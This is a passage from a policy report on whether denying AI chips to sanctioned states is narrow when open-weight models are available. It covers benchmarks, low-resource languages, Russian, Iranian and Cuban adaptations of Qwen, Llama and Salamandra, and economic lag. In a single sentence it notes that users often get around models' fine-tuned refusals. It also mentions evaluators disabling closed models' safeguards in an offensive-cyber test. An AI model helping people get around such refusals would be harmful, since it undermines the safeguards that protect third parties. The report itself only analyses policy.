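| Office administration | 88.5% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 87.2% | 77.8% | 45.9% |
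| Law | 87.1% | 61.5% | 43.6% |

The model scores almost equally well in every field on chat, but its scores on exam questions, which have correct answers, are lower and vary more between fields. The chat score is a fair guide for a clerk who wants a politer version of a letter, because the clerk can judge the result. A nurse asking about a drug interaction often can't tell whether the answer is right, so the exam scores are a better indication of her risk. Most nurses' questions are easier than a graduate exam, though, so the exam score of 48 per cent probably understates how well the model would do in a clinic.

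Saad-Falcon and colleagues also use the chat scores to calculate that gpt-oss-120b covers occupations worth $20.3 trillion, or nearly 70 per cent of American GDP. They caution that this is an upper bound, and it is a very loose one, because a model can answer most questions about farming without being able to do most of the work on a farm.

Answers are worse on cheaper hardware. Qwen3-14B, which fits on an ordinary gaming card, averaged 60 per cent across the four sets of queries. On a recent iPhone, Qwen3-4B got 38 per cent right on a smaller sample and took 37 seconds per question. In many poor countries far more people have phones than computers, and most of those phones cost less than a recent iPhone. For people with these phones, a server that answers over the mobile network would be much more useful than a model on the phone.

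Quantization also reduces accuracy somewhat. Each halving of the bits per weight, from 16 to 8 and then to 4, lowered it by about 2.5 percentage points on average. On graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5 per cent at 16 bits to 49 per cent at 4, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3-4B at 16 bits. A state short of memory can therefore use 4-bit weights without losing much accuracy.

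The choices of people who have access to both open and closed models are another form of evidence. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) examined 21 million scientific articles to see which language models researchers had used as tools or objects of study. Among papers that relied on one family of models, the share using an open-weight family reached 44 per cent in the first half of 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions accounted for much of the growth, but the share was still about 28 per cent among papers with no visible link to China, after adjustment for field and date. Some scientists choose open models because others can rerun the work, so their choices don't depend only on quality. Even so, many researchers who could have paid for a closed model found an open one good enough.

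### Languages with little training data

Saad-Falcon and colleagues removed all non-English messages from the chat data, so their 88.9 per cent figure covers only English. The ministry, however, wants a chatbot in the national language.

Models learn a language mainly from text, and the internet has far more text in English, Spanish or Russian than in Shona or Lingala. A model trained on little text in a language makes more grammatical mistakes in it and understands questions less reliably. It also tends to split the language's words into more tokens. An answer that needs twice as many tokens as its English equivalent takes about twice as much computation and twice as long to generate.

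IrokoBench, a test from 2024, measures the effect in 17 African languages, including Shona, widely spoken in Zimbabwe, and Lingala and Swahili, widely spoken in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Human translators put questions on logic, arithmetic and general knowledge into each language. All the models did much worse than in English or French, and open models' scores fell most. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached only 63 per cent of GPT-4o's performance. Newer open models are much stronger overall, so the gap in these languages may have narrowed since, though not necessarily as fast as in English.

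Translating the questions into English first helped some of the larger English-centred models. A ministry could put a translation program between the user and the model, but the program's mistakes would add to the model's. Zimbabwe could also offer the service in English, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in French, since these are official languages there. That would mostly benefit people with more schooling, who probably need it less.

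The sanctioned states with the most restricted access to chips are better placed on language. Cubans speak Spanish, which models from all the large developers support. North Korea could use models from South Korea, where LG's EXAONE 4.0, which supports Korean, English and Spanish, was among the strongest models that could run on a gaming graphics card in summer 2025. The South Korean vocabulary and references would fit imperfectly, and Pyongyang would have political objections to them. Russian companies adapt foreign open models to Russian. Iran probably falls in between, because Persian has less text online than Russian but far more than Lingala.

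### Facts and current information

About a quarter of ChatGPT messages ask for information, and a model that fits on one chip can be worse at providing it than its general score suggests. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had chosen because its models often got them wrong. Without access to the web, gpt-oss-120b answered 17 per cent correctly and 78 per cent wrongly, while GPT-4o had answered 38 per cent correctly. This qualifies the earlier comparison of the two models, because the newer, smaller one reasons better but recalls fewer facts, and it seldom declines to answer when it lacks one.

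Most everyday questions are easier than these, and a ministry can reduce the problem by having the chatbot look up facts in a database. This works well for limited subjects with reliable documents, such as vaccination schedules, exam syllabuses or pension rules.

News, prices and weather are harder because someone has to keep collecting them. A downloaded model has no information about anything after its training, so without search it will present last year's exchange rate as current. Commercial chatbots get recent information through a web search engine. Russia has Yandex and China has several search engines, but a small sanctioned state would need to build its own index or rely on a foreign service that could cut it off.

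### Long tasks with many steps

An agent has to get many steps right in a row. If it completes each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it will finish 82 per cent of the time. A difference in quality that a user would hardly notice in a chat can therefore determine whether an agent is worth using.

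Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of agents. On 80 tasks that required typing commands into a computer, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 28 per cent when run on an Apple desktop, compared with about 89 per cent of chat messages. The open model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded on 37.5 per cent. On 165 research questions that required tools, MiniMax-M2.5 got 14 per cent right and a smaller Qwen model 6 per cent. Running the same models on eight H100s added only about two points, so the desktop's hardware explains little of their low scores.

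The software that controlled the agents may have been part of the problem. Kimi K2.5 scores seven points higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch's index but succeeded on 29 per cent of the computer tasks, no better than gpt-oss-120b on the same hardware. With so few tasks, chance could also explain some of the results. The results are a reason to doubt that a small model can take over routine office work, but they probably understate what a well-designed agent could do.

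The largest open models do much better. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined four tests covering software engineering, web research and knowledge work, and measured how long open models took to match the first closed models of the agent era. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. In the previous generation, when the main advance was reasoning, an open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview.

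These intervals measure how quickly open models reached a fixed level of capability, and closed models had improved further by then. But the intervals suggest that an excluded state with enough hardware would not have to wait years for useful agents. Cloutier and colleagues consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products popular.

Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they still use Fable 5, a closed model, for their own daily work. They say this is partly because Anthropic has built better software around its model and partly because public benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. An excluded state could write similar software or download an open-source version, but it would have more trouble finding the chips to run K3.

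### Advice on health and farming

A chatbot's effect on care depends partly on what nurses do with its answers, so test scores alone are not enough to measure it. The best-known field trial took place in 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi and covered nearly 40,000 patient visits. A program based on GPT-4o read the clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda reported that clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. They found no statistically significant difference in how patients fared.

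GPT-4o is a closed model, so the trial is only indirect evidence about local ones. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scores well above GPT-4o, which suggests that a ministry could build something similar on its own server. But OpenAI designed the test and both models. The Nairobi clinics worked in English, kept electronic records and had staff who could judge the warnings. A village clinic with paper records and a nurse who asks questions in Lingala would be a much harder setting.

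Farming advice depends even more on local conditions. A model's general knowledge of cassava diseases is of limited use without data on local rainfall, soil and prices, which a ministry would have to supply. Farmers with sick plants will also often want to send photographs. Because gpt-oss-120b handles only text, the ministry would need a different model for this, such as Gemma 4. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested only text, so their results don't cover photographs.

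### Which tasks local models serve well

Writing and practical guidance together make up about half of ChatGPT use, and a model running on one chip can do much of that work. The table separates what a state could do with a single card or H100 from what it could do with enough hardware for the largest open models. The ratings are rough, especially for languages and farming, where there is little evidence.

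| Task | One gaming card or H100 | Largest open models | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, editing and summarising in a major language | Well served | Well served | Users must check facts that the model adds |
| School tutoring and general practical advice | Well served | Well served | Few tests of long conversations |
| Single programming questions | Well served | Well served | Less reliable on the hardest problems |
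| Questions about documents the ministry supplies | Well served | Well served | Someone must keep the documents up to date |
| Health, legal and farming advice | Partly served | Partly served | Users often cannot spot mistakes |
| Advanced engineering and science | Partly served | Partly served | Small models fail most of the hardest problems |
| Facts and news without a search engine | Poorly served | Poorly served | No information after training |
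| Any of these in a language with little training data | Poorly served | Partly served | More mistakes and higher cost per answer |
| Long agent tasks | Poorly served | Partly served | Errors accumulate, and large models need many chips |

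## What Russia, Iran and other sanctioned states have done with open models

Russia is the best-documented case of a sanctioned state using foreign open models. American developers do not offer their services there and the US government blocks chip sales to the country, yet Russian cloud companies sell access to Qwen, DeepSeek and even OpenAI's gpt-oss. Iran, Cuba and North Korea could have downloaded the same models but appear to have done much less with them.

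### How much Russian businesses use them

The best figures come from the cloud companies themselves, which the business daily Kommersant surveyed for *Восточный ветер в облаках*. Clients of Yandex AI Studio, the business AI platform of Russia's largest search company, used 597 billion tokens in the first half of 2026, 18 times as many as a year earlier. MWS Cloud, which belongs to the mobile operator MTS, reported only on Chinese models. The table converts Yandex's percentages into tokens.

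| Model | Yandex AI Studio | MWS Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's own models | 322 billion (54%) | – |
| Qwen | 127 billion (21.2%) | 261 billion |
| DeepSeek | 81 billion (13.5%) | less than Kimi |
| gpt-oss | 45 billion (7.5%) | – |
| GLM | – | 91 billion |
| Kimi | – | 81 billion |

MTS reported a total of 400 billion tokens for Chinese models, but the three leading models alone add up to 434 billion. The higher figure fits better with the company's claim that use had grown more than elevenfold compared with all of 2025 (CNews, *Потребление китайских LLM в России выросло более чем в 11 раз*, 2026). A third platform, Cloud.ru, reported 18-fold growth without giving absolute numbers.

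All of these claims come from companies that benefit from reporting growth. The claims also leave out consumer chatbots and businesses that run models on their own servers. Companies disagree about the size of the market too. MWS Cloud expects cloud access to language models to bring in almost 1.5 billion roubles in 2026, while a manager at a rival, Turbo Cloud, estimates 10 billion or more.

The volumes are still small. Yandex's 597 billion tokens come to 3.3 billion a day, about a fifteenth of what the national chatbot for ten million people would generate. At the ratio of chips to output in DeepSeek's records, about 36 H800s could handle Yandex's traffic if it arrived evenly, and about 90 could handle a peak of 2.5 times the average. If Yandex's volume grew 18-fold again over the next year, it would exceed the national chatbot's.

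Yandex's share overstates Russian independence, because the company built some of its models on Qwen. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes Yandex's documentation as saying that the company started one model from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B. It started its newer Alice AI from Qwen3-235B, which Yandex says cut training time by an order of magnitude. Models sold under Chinese names made up 35 per cent of the platform's tokens. If every Yandex model there descended from Qwen, the Chinese share would be 89 per cent. The true figure is probably in between, since Yandex trained at least one small model from scratch.

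Russian buyers give practical reasons for choosing Chinese models. Dmitry Cheklov, who runs an advertising-technology company, told Kommersant that for most tasks customers either cannot see or do not care about the difference between a flagship model costing a dollar and a Chinese one costing two cents. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* notes that sanctions also make Western services hard to pay for. An executive at Selectel, a hosting company, said most clients run the models on Russian infrastructure because using a Chinese developer's own service would still send their data abroad.

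### How T-Bank turned Qwen into a Russian model

T-Bank, which has more than 46 million customers, wanted assistants for its customers and staff. *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T team, 2025) describes how the bank's engineers built a model for them from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had already trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The bank published its model, T-Pro 2.0, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

The engineers began with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Qwen's tokenizer breaks Russian words into many pieces, so they replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in its vocabulary with Cyrillic ones. Across eight languages written in Cyrillic, the average word fell from 3.6 tokens to 2.7, so the same answer takes a quarter fewer tokens to write.

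Next they trained the model on another 40 billion tokens of questions and answers, about half of them in Russian. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this stage took about 8×10²¹ operations, roughly a nine-hundredth of Alibaba's original run. That is below the 10²² threshold at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require approval. At the 16-bit precision the team used, 16 H100s could complete this stage in about two weeks.

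The engineers then fine-tuned the model on about 500,000 examples. For most of them, Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3 wrote eight candidate answers, and a scoring model the team had trained helped select the best. Chinese open models supplied both the starting weights and much of the fine-tuning data. In a last round, the team trained T-Pro on pairs of its own answers to prefer the better one.

The team also added a small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time for the main model to check, which made generation about 1.85 times as fast. The team's public demo serves around 20 people at once from one H100. At 4 bits per weight, the model would need about 16 gigabytes of memory and would fit on a gaming graphics card.

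The team's own results suggest which abilities the extra training improved. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | General knowledge in Russian (MERA) | Difficult chat requests in Russian (WildChat) | Russian olympiad mathematics (T-Math) | Graduate-level science in Russian (ruGPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Pro 2.0 | 0.66 | 72.6 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.58 | 59.6 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GigaChat 2 Max (Sber) | 0.67 | 10.1 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
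| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 41.4 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

T-Pro is clearly better than Qwen at Russian conversation and general knowledge, but about equal to it in mathematics and science. Alibaba had already paid to develop the reasoning ability that T-Pro inherited from Qwen. The chat scores may be biased, because a DeepSeek model judged the answers and T-Pro had learned partly from another DeepSeek model. The mathematics comparison with GPT-4o favors T-Pro, because GPT-4o was not built to reason at length before answering.

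T-Bank spent about 120 million roubles (roughly $1.5 million at the time) on the model, according to www1.ru's *T-Bank Launches Russian Language Model T-Pro 2.0* (2025), which cites the Russian news outlet RBC. The bank's parent company, T-Technologies (2024), had claimed that building an earlier T-Pro on an existing model, Qwen 2.5, cost 80 to 90 per cent less than training from scratch, but it gave no breakdown. The figure is plausible, because adaptation saves more than 99 per cent of the computation in the main training stage but a company still has to pay for engineers, data and failed experiments.

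### The dispute over GigaChat

Sber, Russia's state-controlled savings bank, says it trained its GigaChat models itself. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, says that the companies in the AI Alliance, a Russian industry group, have built their language models as a "sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers" (AI Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions*, 2026). The same statement cites T-Bank's models as evidence of Russian progress, although T-Bank says it built them on Qwen.

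The exile newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded, according to bne IntelliNews, that Yandex, T-Bank, MTS and the online retailer Wildberries had all built theirs on Qwen, and that only GigaChat was technically independent. Sber's developers acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3 inspired GigaChat's design. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion per token, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion.

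DeepSeek has published both its design and its weights. A company that copies only the design still has to train its own weights from random numbers, at nearly the full cost, while one that copies the weights skips most of that work. The Moscow Times' *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's code formed the basis of GigaChat MAX, which could mean that its developer copied either the design or the weights. *A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications* (2025), by the pseudonymous Duo:Uno, alleges that GigaChat 2 and 3 are lightly modified copies of DeepSeek's models. Moderators at the forum LessWrong rejected the post, and the allegation remains unverified.

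Sber's own test results are some evidence that it did not simply copy DeepSeek. On MMLU, a broad exam, the company's model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* gives the 700-billion-parameter GigaChat 3.1 a score of 79.9 before fine-tuning, against 87.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. A relabelled copy should have scored close to the original unless later training had damaged it. Version 3.5 reached 85.3, still below a smaller DeepSeek model at 88.7. Sber had no obvious reason to invent a gap that makes its own model look worse. Both companies have published their weights, so an independent laboratory could largely settle the question by comparing them.

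Outside assessments of GigaChat's quality are mostly unflattering. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the 2025 models in *Import AI 417* and found the open versions weaker than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He doubted the closed version's scores because its coding result was so much higher than the open version's (0.871 against 0.378). In 2026 Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), an entry on a Russian-language leaderboard, ranks that version 22nd. Bias against Sber is unlikely to explain the ranking, because the AI Alliance, whose supervisory board Vedyakhin chairs, hosts the leaderboard.

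If Sber trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch, on as much text as DeepSeek used, the run took about 3×10²⁴ operations. That is three times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether, and Sber would have reached it despite the chip embargo on Russia. The result was apparently worse than models Sber could have downloaded for free, but having its own model protects the bank if China decides to stop publishing them. Vedyakhin does not expect China to cut Russia off, though he says that access "may simply become more regulated".

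### What Russian offices and schools do with the models

Forbes Russia examined the digital plans of 55 government bodies for 2026 to 2028, and RB.RU's *Российские ведомства планируют использовать для работы зарубежный ИИ* summarises the findings. Forty had not yet chosen a model. Among those that had, Qwen was the most popular foreign choice. The transport inspectorate plans to use it to process citizens' complaints and requests, and the trade ministry plans to use it to work with documents. The finance ministry is developing an agent to answer letters from the public and has tested GigaChat and models from MTS and Yandex for it. The compulsory health insurance fund wants to use Russian models to estimate patients' health risks.

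Russia's culture ministry intends to use a model from Meta to find museum objects from photographs, even though the country has banned Meta as extremist. The Federal Medical-Biological Agency, which runs hospitals and clinics, also listed Meta's models.

These are plans, and some agencies told Forbes they had named a foreign model only as an example. But their reasons are much like those a ministry in an excluded state would have. The transport inspectorate chose Qwen for its quality, speed and modest server requirements. The alcohol and tobacco regulator wanted a model that was free of charge, freely distributed and able to run without outside services. A security analyst told Forbes that agencies already run foreign models on their own closed networks.

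A law Russia adopted in July 2026 allows for this practice. It reserves the label "sovereign" for models that a Russian company develops and controls at every stage, but also creates a "national" category for models that may include foreign open-source components. T-Pro could presumably qualify as national. According to HotNews.ro's *Rusia va începe testarea modelelor AI pentru respectarea „valorilor tradiționale”*, which relays anonymous sources of the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, a model with either status can compete for government contracts and use government data. To gain either status, the developer must have a laboratory test whether the model's answers respect "traditional values".

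Russia's education minister, Sergei Kravtsov, has promised pupils a "sovereign" model before the end of the current school year, according to The Moscow Times' *«Такой нет в мире». В России для школ готовят «суверенную» нейросеть* (2026). He described it as a protected network, safe for children, that would supplement ordinary teaching. The newspaper, which publishes from exile, expects the model to carry censorship and propaganda. The service is still only a promise, but it would be close to the tutoring that people elsewhere get from ChatGPT.

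A downloaded model can also give politically slanted answers. In *Iva's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Iva put 21 politically sensitive questions about Russia to GigaChat 3 and an equivalent set about China to Qwen3-235B. Qwen gave 19 answers that favoured the Chinese Communist Party's position, whether asked in English or Chinese. GigaChat gave three pro-Russian answers in Russian and none in English. This was a quick check, and another model, Claude, wrote the questions and graded the replies. It tested GigaChat's published weights, not Sber's own service, which may filter answers further.

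### What Russian users still lack

Most Russian users do without the best closed models or reach them through workarounds. Agent work is a weak point of Russian models. The Gen-T team did not train T-Pro to use tools and expects it to be no better at this than Qwen3-32B, and perhaps slightly worse. Businesses can get better agents from larger Chinese models. Artur Samigullin, who runs Yandex AI Studio, says clients' use of these models has grown more than fivefold in a year because they work well as agents.

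Some of the larger models are available from Russian data centres. Turbo Cloud, part of the Rostelecom telecoms group, announced in August 2026 that it had added new models to its catalogue, and CNews' *Миллион токенов контекста и 753 млрд параметров* (2026) mentions one with 753 billion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, the weights of such a model take up about 377 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H100s. A provider can therefore serve it to a few companies with very little hardware.

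Russia's unofficial imports of AI servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe, as cited by bne IntelliNews. Use of accelerators in Russian clouds can keep growing for a while because companies can work their existing machines harder, but eventually they will run out of spare capacity. Russia cannot yet replace the imports. The Taiwanese company TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors after the invasion of Ukraine. *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, published by The Russia Program, reports that Chinese factories refuse the work for fear of American sanctions. AI accelerators from the Russian chip designer Baikal are not due until about 2029 or 2030.

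Electricity is another constraint, at least around Moscow, where utilities are refusing to connect new data centres. A public chatbot would need only two megawatts, so the refusals matter mainly for agents and training.

### Iran's small models and national platform

Iranian developers have also adapted foreign open models, though the Persian models whose origins are public are much smaller than T-Pro. Researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind, published in 2024, from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They added 10,000 Persian tokens to its vocabulary and trained it on nearly 2 billion tokens of Persian text. By the formula used for T-Pro, that training takes about 8×10¹⁹ operations, or a few days on one H100. Part AI, an Iranian company, made its Dorna model from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

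The trade-control clause in Meta's licence did not prevent either project. Models of this size need about 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight and run on an ordinary gaming card. They can draft and summarise text but are too small to be reliable on facts or long tasks. Newer multilingual models such as Qwen3 support Persian without adaptation, so an Iranian company today would have less reason to start from Llama.

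In March 2025 Iran's government showed a prototype of a national AI platform that it had developed with Sharif University of Technology. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, said the platform used open-source infrastructure and would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. This is a state claim, and "open-source infrastructure" could refer to the serving software rather than to a downloaded model. The announcement does not establish which chips the platform uses or how many people use it.

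The promise to work offline would matter a great deal in Iran, because the government itself often cuts the connection, as it did during the war with Israel in June 2025. During a shutdown, a pupil or a doctor could still consult a model inside the country. But a working national chatbot would also make it easier for the government to cut its citizens off from everything else online. Iran's armed forces and police are also interested in open models, according to The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*.

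### Cuba and North Korea

Cuba's best-known project is Cecilia, a model from an artificial intelligence group at the University of Havana. The group says Cecilia is based on Salamandra, a family of open models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The center released Salamandra in sizes up to 40 billion parameters. The Havana group started from the smallest, which has 2 billion, and trained it further on Cuban writing so that it would learn the country's vocabulary and references.

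At 16 bits per weight, Cecilia takes up about 4 gigabytes, so a student can run it on a laptop battery during a power cut. It is a research model and far too small to advise a nurse safely. Larger open models write good Spanish, so a Cuban with a gaming graphics card would be better off with Gemma 4 for most everyday tasks. Cecilia is valuable for its local knowledge and for the training it gives Cuban engineers. It is not clear from the group's description how widely Cubans use Cecilia or any other downloaded model.

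North Korea is the hardest case to document, because most of its people can reach only a domestic network and few foreigners can observe what runs on it. Its AI researchers are competent and have published on subjects such as recognising whether people are wearing masks correctly. In early 2025, foreign news outlets reported that a state-media video showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University using ChatGPT, a closed American service. The video shows that some researchers know the technology and can reach the outside internet, which is all they would need to download an open model, but it does not show that any clinic or school has one.

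### Why the results differ

All four states had access to the same files, so the supply of models cannot explain the differences. The cost of adapting a model cannot explain them either. The paper on T-Pro 2.0 lists 15 contributors, and the model cost about $1.5 million. Iran could certainly assemble such a team, and North Korea, whose programmers earn money for the state by working remotely for foreign companies under false names, probably could too. A government content to use Qwen as published could avoid this expense.

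Hardware explains more of the difference in model size between Russia and countries such as Iran and Cuba. Russia's banks and internet companies owned large data centres before 2022 and unofficially imported thousands of AI servers afterwards, so they could serve models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The published Iranian and Cuban projects stayed at 8 billion or fewer. A small model does not prove that its developers lacked chips, since university groups everywhere work with small models, but a country needs more than a few gaming cards to offer anything larger to the public.

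Russian companies also had paying customers. T-Bank made its model because it had to answer 46 million clients, and the cloud companies host Qwen because businesses pay to use it. Cuba has few companies that could finance such a service, and power cuts from its failing grid would interrupt it. Lifting the chip embargo would do little to fix either problem.

The economist Aleksei Kiselev, in a 2026 Carnegie Politika commentary on Russia's place in the AI race, puts more weight on political institutions. He argues that weak property rights, weak courts and the emigration of specialists keep Russia from producing its own OpenAI. In Iran, he writes, sanctions helped local versions of Amazon and Uber flourish in the 2010s, until members of the elite seized the businesses and many entrepreneurs gave up. His argument explains well why neither country leads in AI, but it is less helpful in explaining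 why Russia has done more than Iran with open models, because by his account property rights are weak in both.

Control of information probably matters most in North Korea, which severely punishes people for distributing South Korean films. An open model trained on internet text can describe South Korean television dramas and foreign elections. Fine-tuning can make a model refuse to discuss these subjects, but users often get around the refusals. A government that fears this could limit the model to a few trusted offices, but then ordinary people would not benefit, no matter how many chips the country had.

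Russia and Iran tolerate more outside information, so they can more easily let the public use these models. Even so, Russian officials accept some loss of quality in return for control. Sber has offered to build models for friendly governments. Vedyakhin said these would at first be slower than Anthropic's or DeepSeek's and "in some areas not as smart", but would correspond to traditional values, according to *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values* by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

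## Whether open models make the denial narrow

Cuba has done little with open models, partly because its power grid is weak and it lacks paying customers. Chip suppliers caused neither problem. Judging whether a denial is narrow requires separating the benefits it takes away from those people would have lacked anyway.

### What denial costs ordinary people

The argument compares two situations. In one, people can use any AI that suppliers sell. In the other, suppliers withhold frontier training compute, and people run open models on whatever chips they can still get.

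cost of denial = value of AI with full access − value of open models on the permitted chips

The denial is narrow if this difference is small and stays small. For that to happen, ordinary uses must need only a trained model and not the means to train one, good models must remain available, and the permitted chips must be able to run them for everyone who wants them.

The value of full access varies widely between countries. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, report that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 per cent were online in 2023. A chip embargo takes very little away from people without a connection, because they could not have used a chatbot anyway.

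People in some states denied advanced chips can also use closed models. Dennis and colleagues list the countries where the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not offer their services in January 2025. Russia, Iran, North Korea, China, Belarus and Syria were on all three lists, but Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were on none. A nurse in Harare with a phone could therefore ask ChatGPT about a drug interaction, even though Zimbabwe's health ministry could not buy an H100 chip. This access reduces what Zimbabwe loses under the chip rules for as long as the service remains available.

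### Three kinds of task

A state denied advanced computing power loses almost nothing in writing, tutoring and general advice in a major language. A model that fits on one chip already does this work well, and a model that is a year newer would add little for someone who wants help making a letter more polite.

The harm from denial is harder to judge for advice that users cannot check, such as the answer to a nurse's question about dosage, and for languages with little training data. Open models do noticeably worse in these cases than in English conversation. But closed models also make mistakes in Lingala, and neither kind has the ministry's treatment guidelines until someone supplies them. Much of the shortfall would remain if the embargo ended, so only the gap between open and closed models counts as harm from denial.

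Long agent tasks need the most computing power, and only the largest open models handle them well. If one request in ten were such a task, a country of ten million users would need about 14,700 chips instead of 1,350.

How much these differences matter overall depends on how much of AI's value comes from each kind of task. The figures below illustrate this with an invented example in which AI with full access has a total value of 100 today and agents then become ten times as valuable.

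| Task | Value with full access today | Share kept under denial | Loss today | Value later | Loss later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, tutoring, general advice | 60 | 95% | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Advice users cannot check, small languages | 30 | 80% | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Agents | 10 | 40% | 6 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | | 15 | 190 | 69 |

The loss rises from 15 to 36 per cent of the total, even though open models have not become worse at anything. People in the excluded state are better off than before, with 121 units of value instead of 85. Whether the denial still counts as narrow depends on whether they are compared with their own past or with people elsewhere today. The definition above uses the second comparison, so a denial can begin narrow and widen without any change in the rules.

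### A gift is not a right

Companies can stop publishing models at any time, so critics can fairly say that open models secure no right to anything. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to plan for this by storing their own copies of the weights, keeping enough chips to run them, and regularly rehearsing the switch from a hosted model to the stored one.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further, arguing that possessing the weights is the strongest form of control a government can have, since no vendor's policy or bankruptcy can take them away. He had in mind the American government, which had just had a dispute with Anthropic and can easily buy chips. His argument applies to Zimbabwe only if the ministry has hardware to run the weights on.

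A formal promise to share AI benefits might be no more secure than a downloaded model. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could go back on such commitments, leaving a country that had planned around them more vulnerable than before. They point to foreign aid, where only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep it, but would need a formal right to have any claim on the next one.

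A related complaint is about who deserves credit for open models. If American officials defended the chip rules by pointing out that Zimbabweans can download Qwen, they would be citing a model made by Alibaba, a company from China, which Washington regards as its main rival. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread passively through markets from those that somebody deliberately shares. Open models belong mostly to the passive kind, so a government that did nothing to spread them cannot present them as its own generosity.

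The source of an open model matters most to those who think the suppliers of computing power owe something to the states they deny. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the argument that everyone bears some of the risk from AI development and should therefore share in the benefits. If so, the obligation to share falls on the countries creating the risk, and a Chinese company's open models do not meet it for them.

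An AI tutor is no less useful to a pupil learning fractions because it runs on a Chinese model. Denying a state computing power may therefore do little harm, even if the supplier club deserves no credit for that. But the club's officials cannot consistently cite Chinese open models as the reason their policy is harmless while trying to stop Chinese companies from publishing them.

### When a short lag is expensive

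How much a six-month lag harms an excluded state depends on how fast AI makes economies grow. If the state follows the same path as other states but L years later, and output grows at an annual rate g, its output is (1 + g)^−L times theirs.

| Annual growth | Shortfall with a six-month lag | Shortfall with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 12% | 23% |

At today's growth rates, hardly anyone would notice. Dennis and colleagues find that economists disagree about how much AI will change those rates. Some expect a modest effect, while others think governments should prepare for far-reaching automation within a decade.

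The table is also based on the assumption that the excluded state grows as fast as the others, only later. If it had the models but too few chips to run them, it would grow more slowly as well. After ten years, an economy growing at 5 per cent a year would be 37 per cent smaller than one that started at the same size and grew at 10 per cent. A shortage of inference chips would then cause much more harm than the lag in models. Poor countries could lose in another way, because AI that replaces labour would erode their current advantage in labour-intensive industries such as garment-making, even if they could run good models themselves.

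Excluded states would still get some of the benefits of faster research. A drug that scientists abroad discover with a frontier model works just as well in Harare, if trade rules let clinics there buy it. A country that would mostly have used other countries' discoveries loses relatively little by being unable to make them with its own AI.

Computer security is the clearest example of an everyday service where a fixed level of quality is not enough, because attackers improve too. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a trailing capability gives a state a minimum level of service but not parity. They cite a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In 41 tasks based on recent flaws in browser software, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. On a simulated company network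 with 32 steps from entry to full control, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. A hospital that relies on K3 to find weaknesses in its systems would miss many that a better-equipped attacker could find.

The gap between that hospital and one in Germany is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse much of this work. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that defenders spend much of their time reading logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first, none of which needs a frontier model. Most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords.

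### Using a model and shaping one

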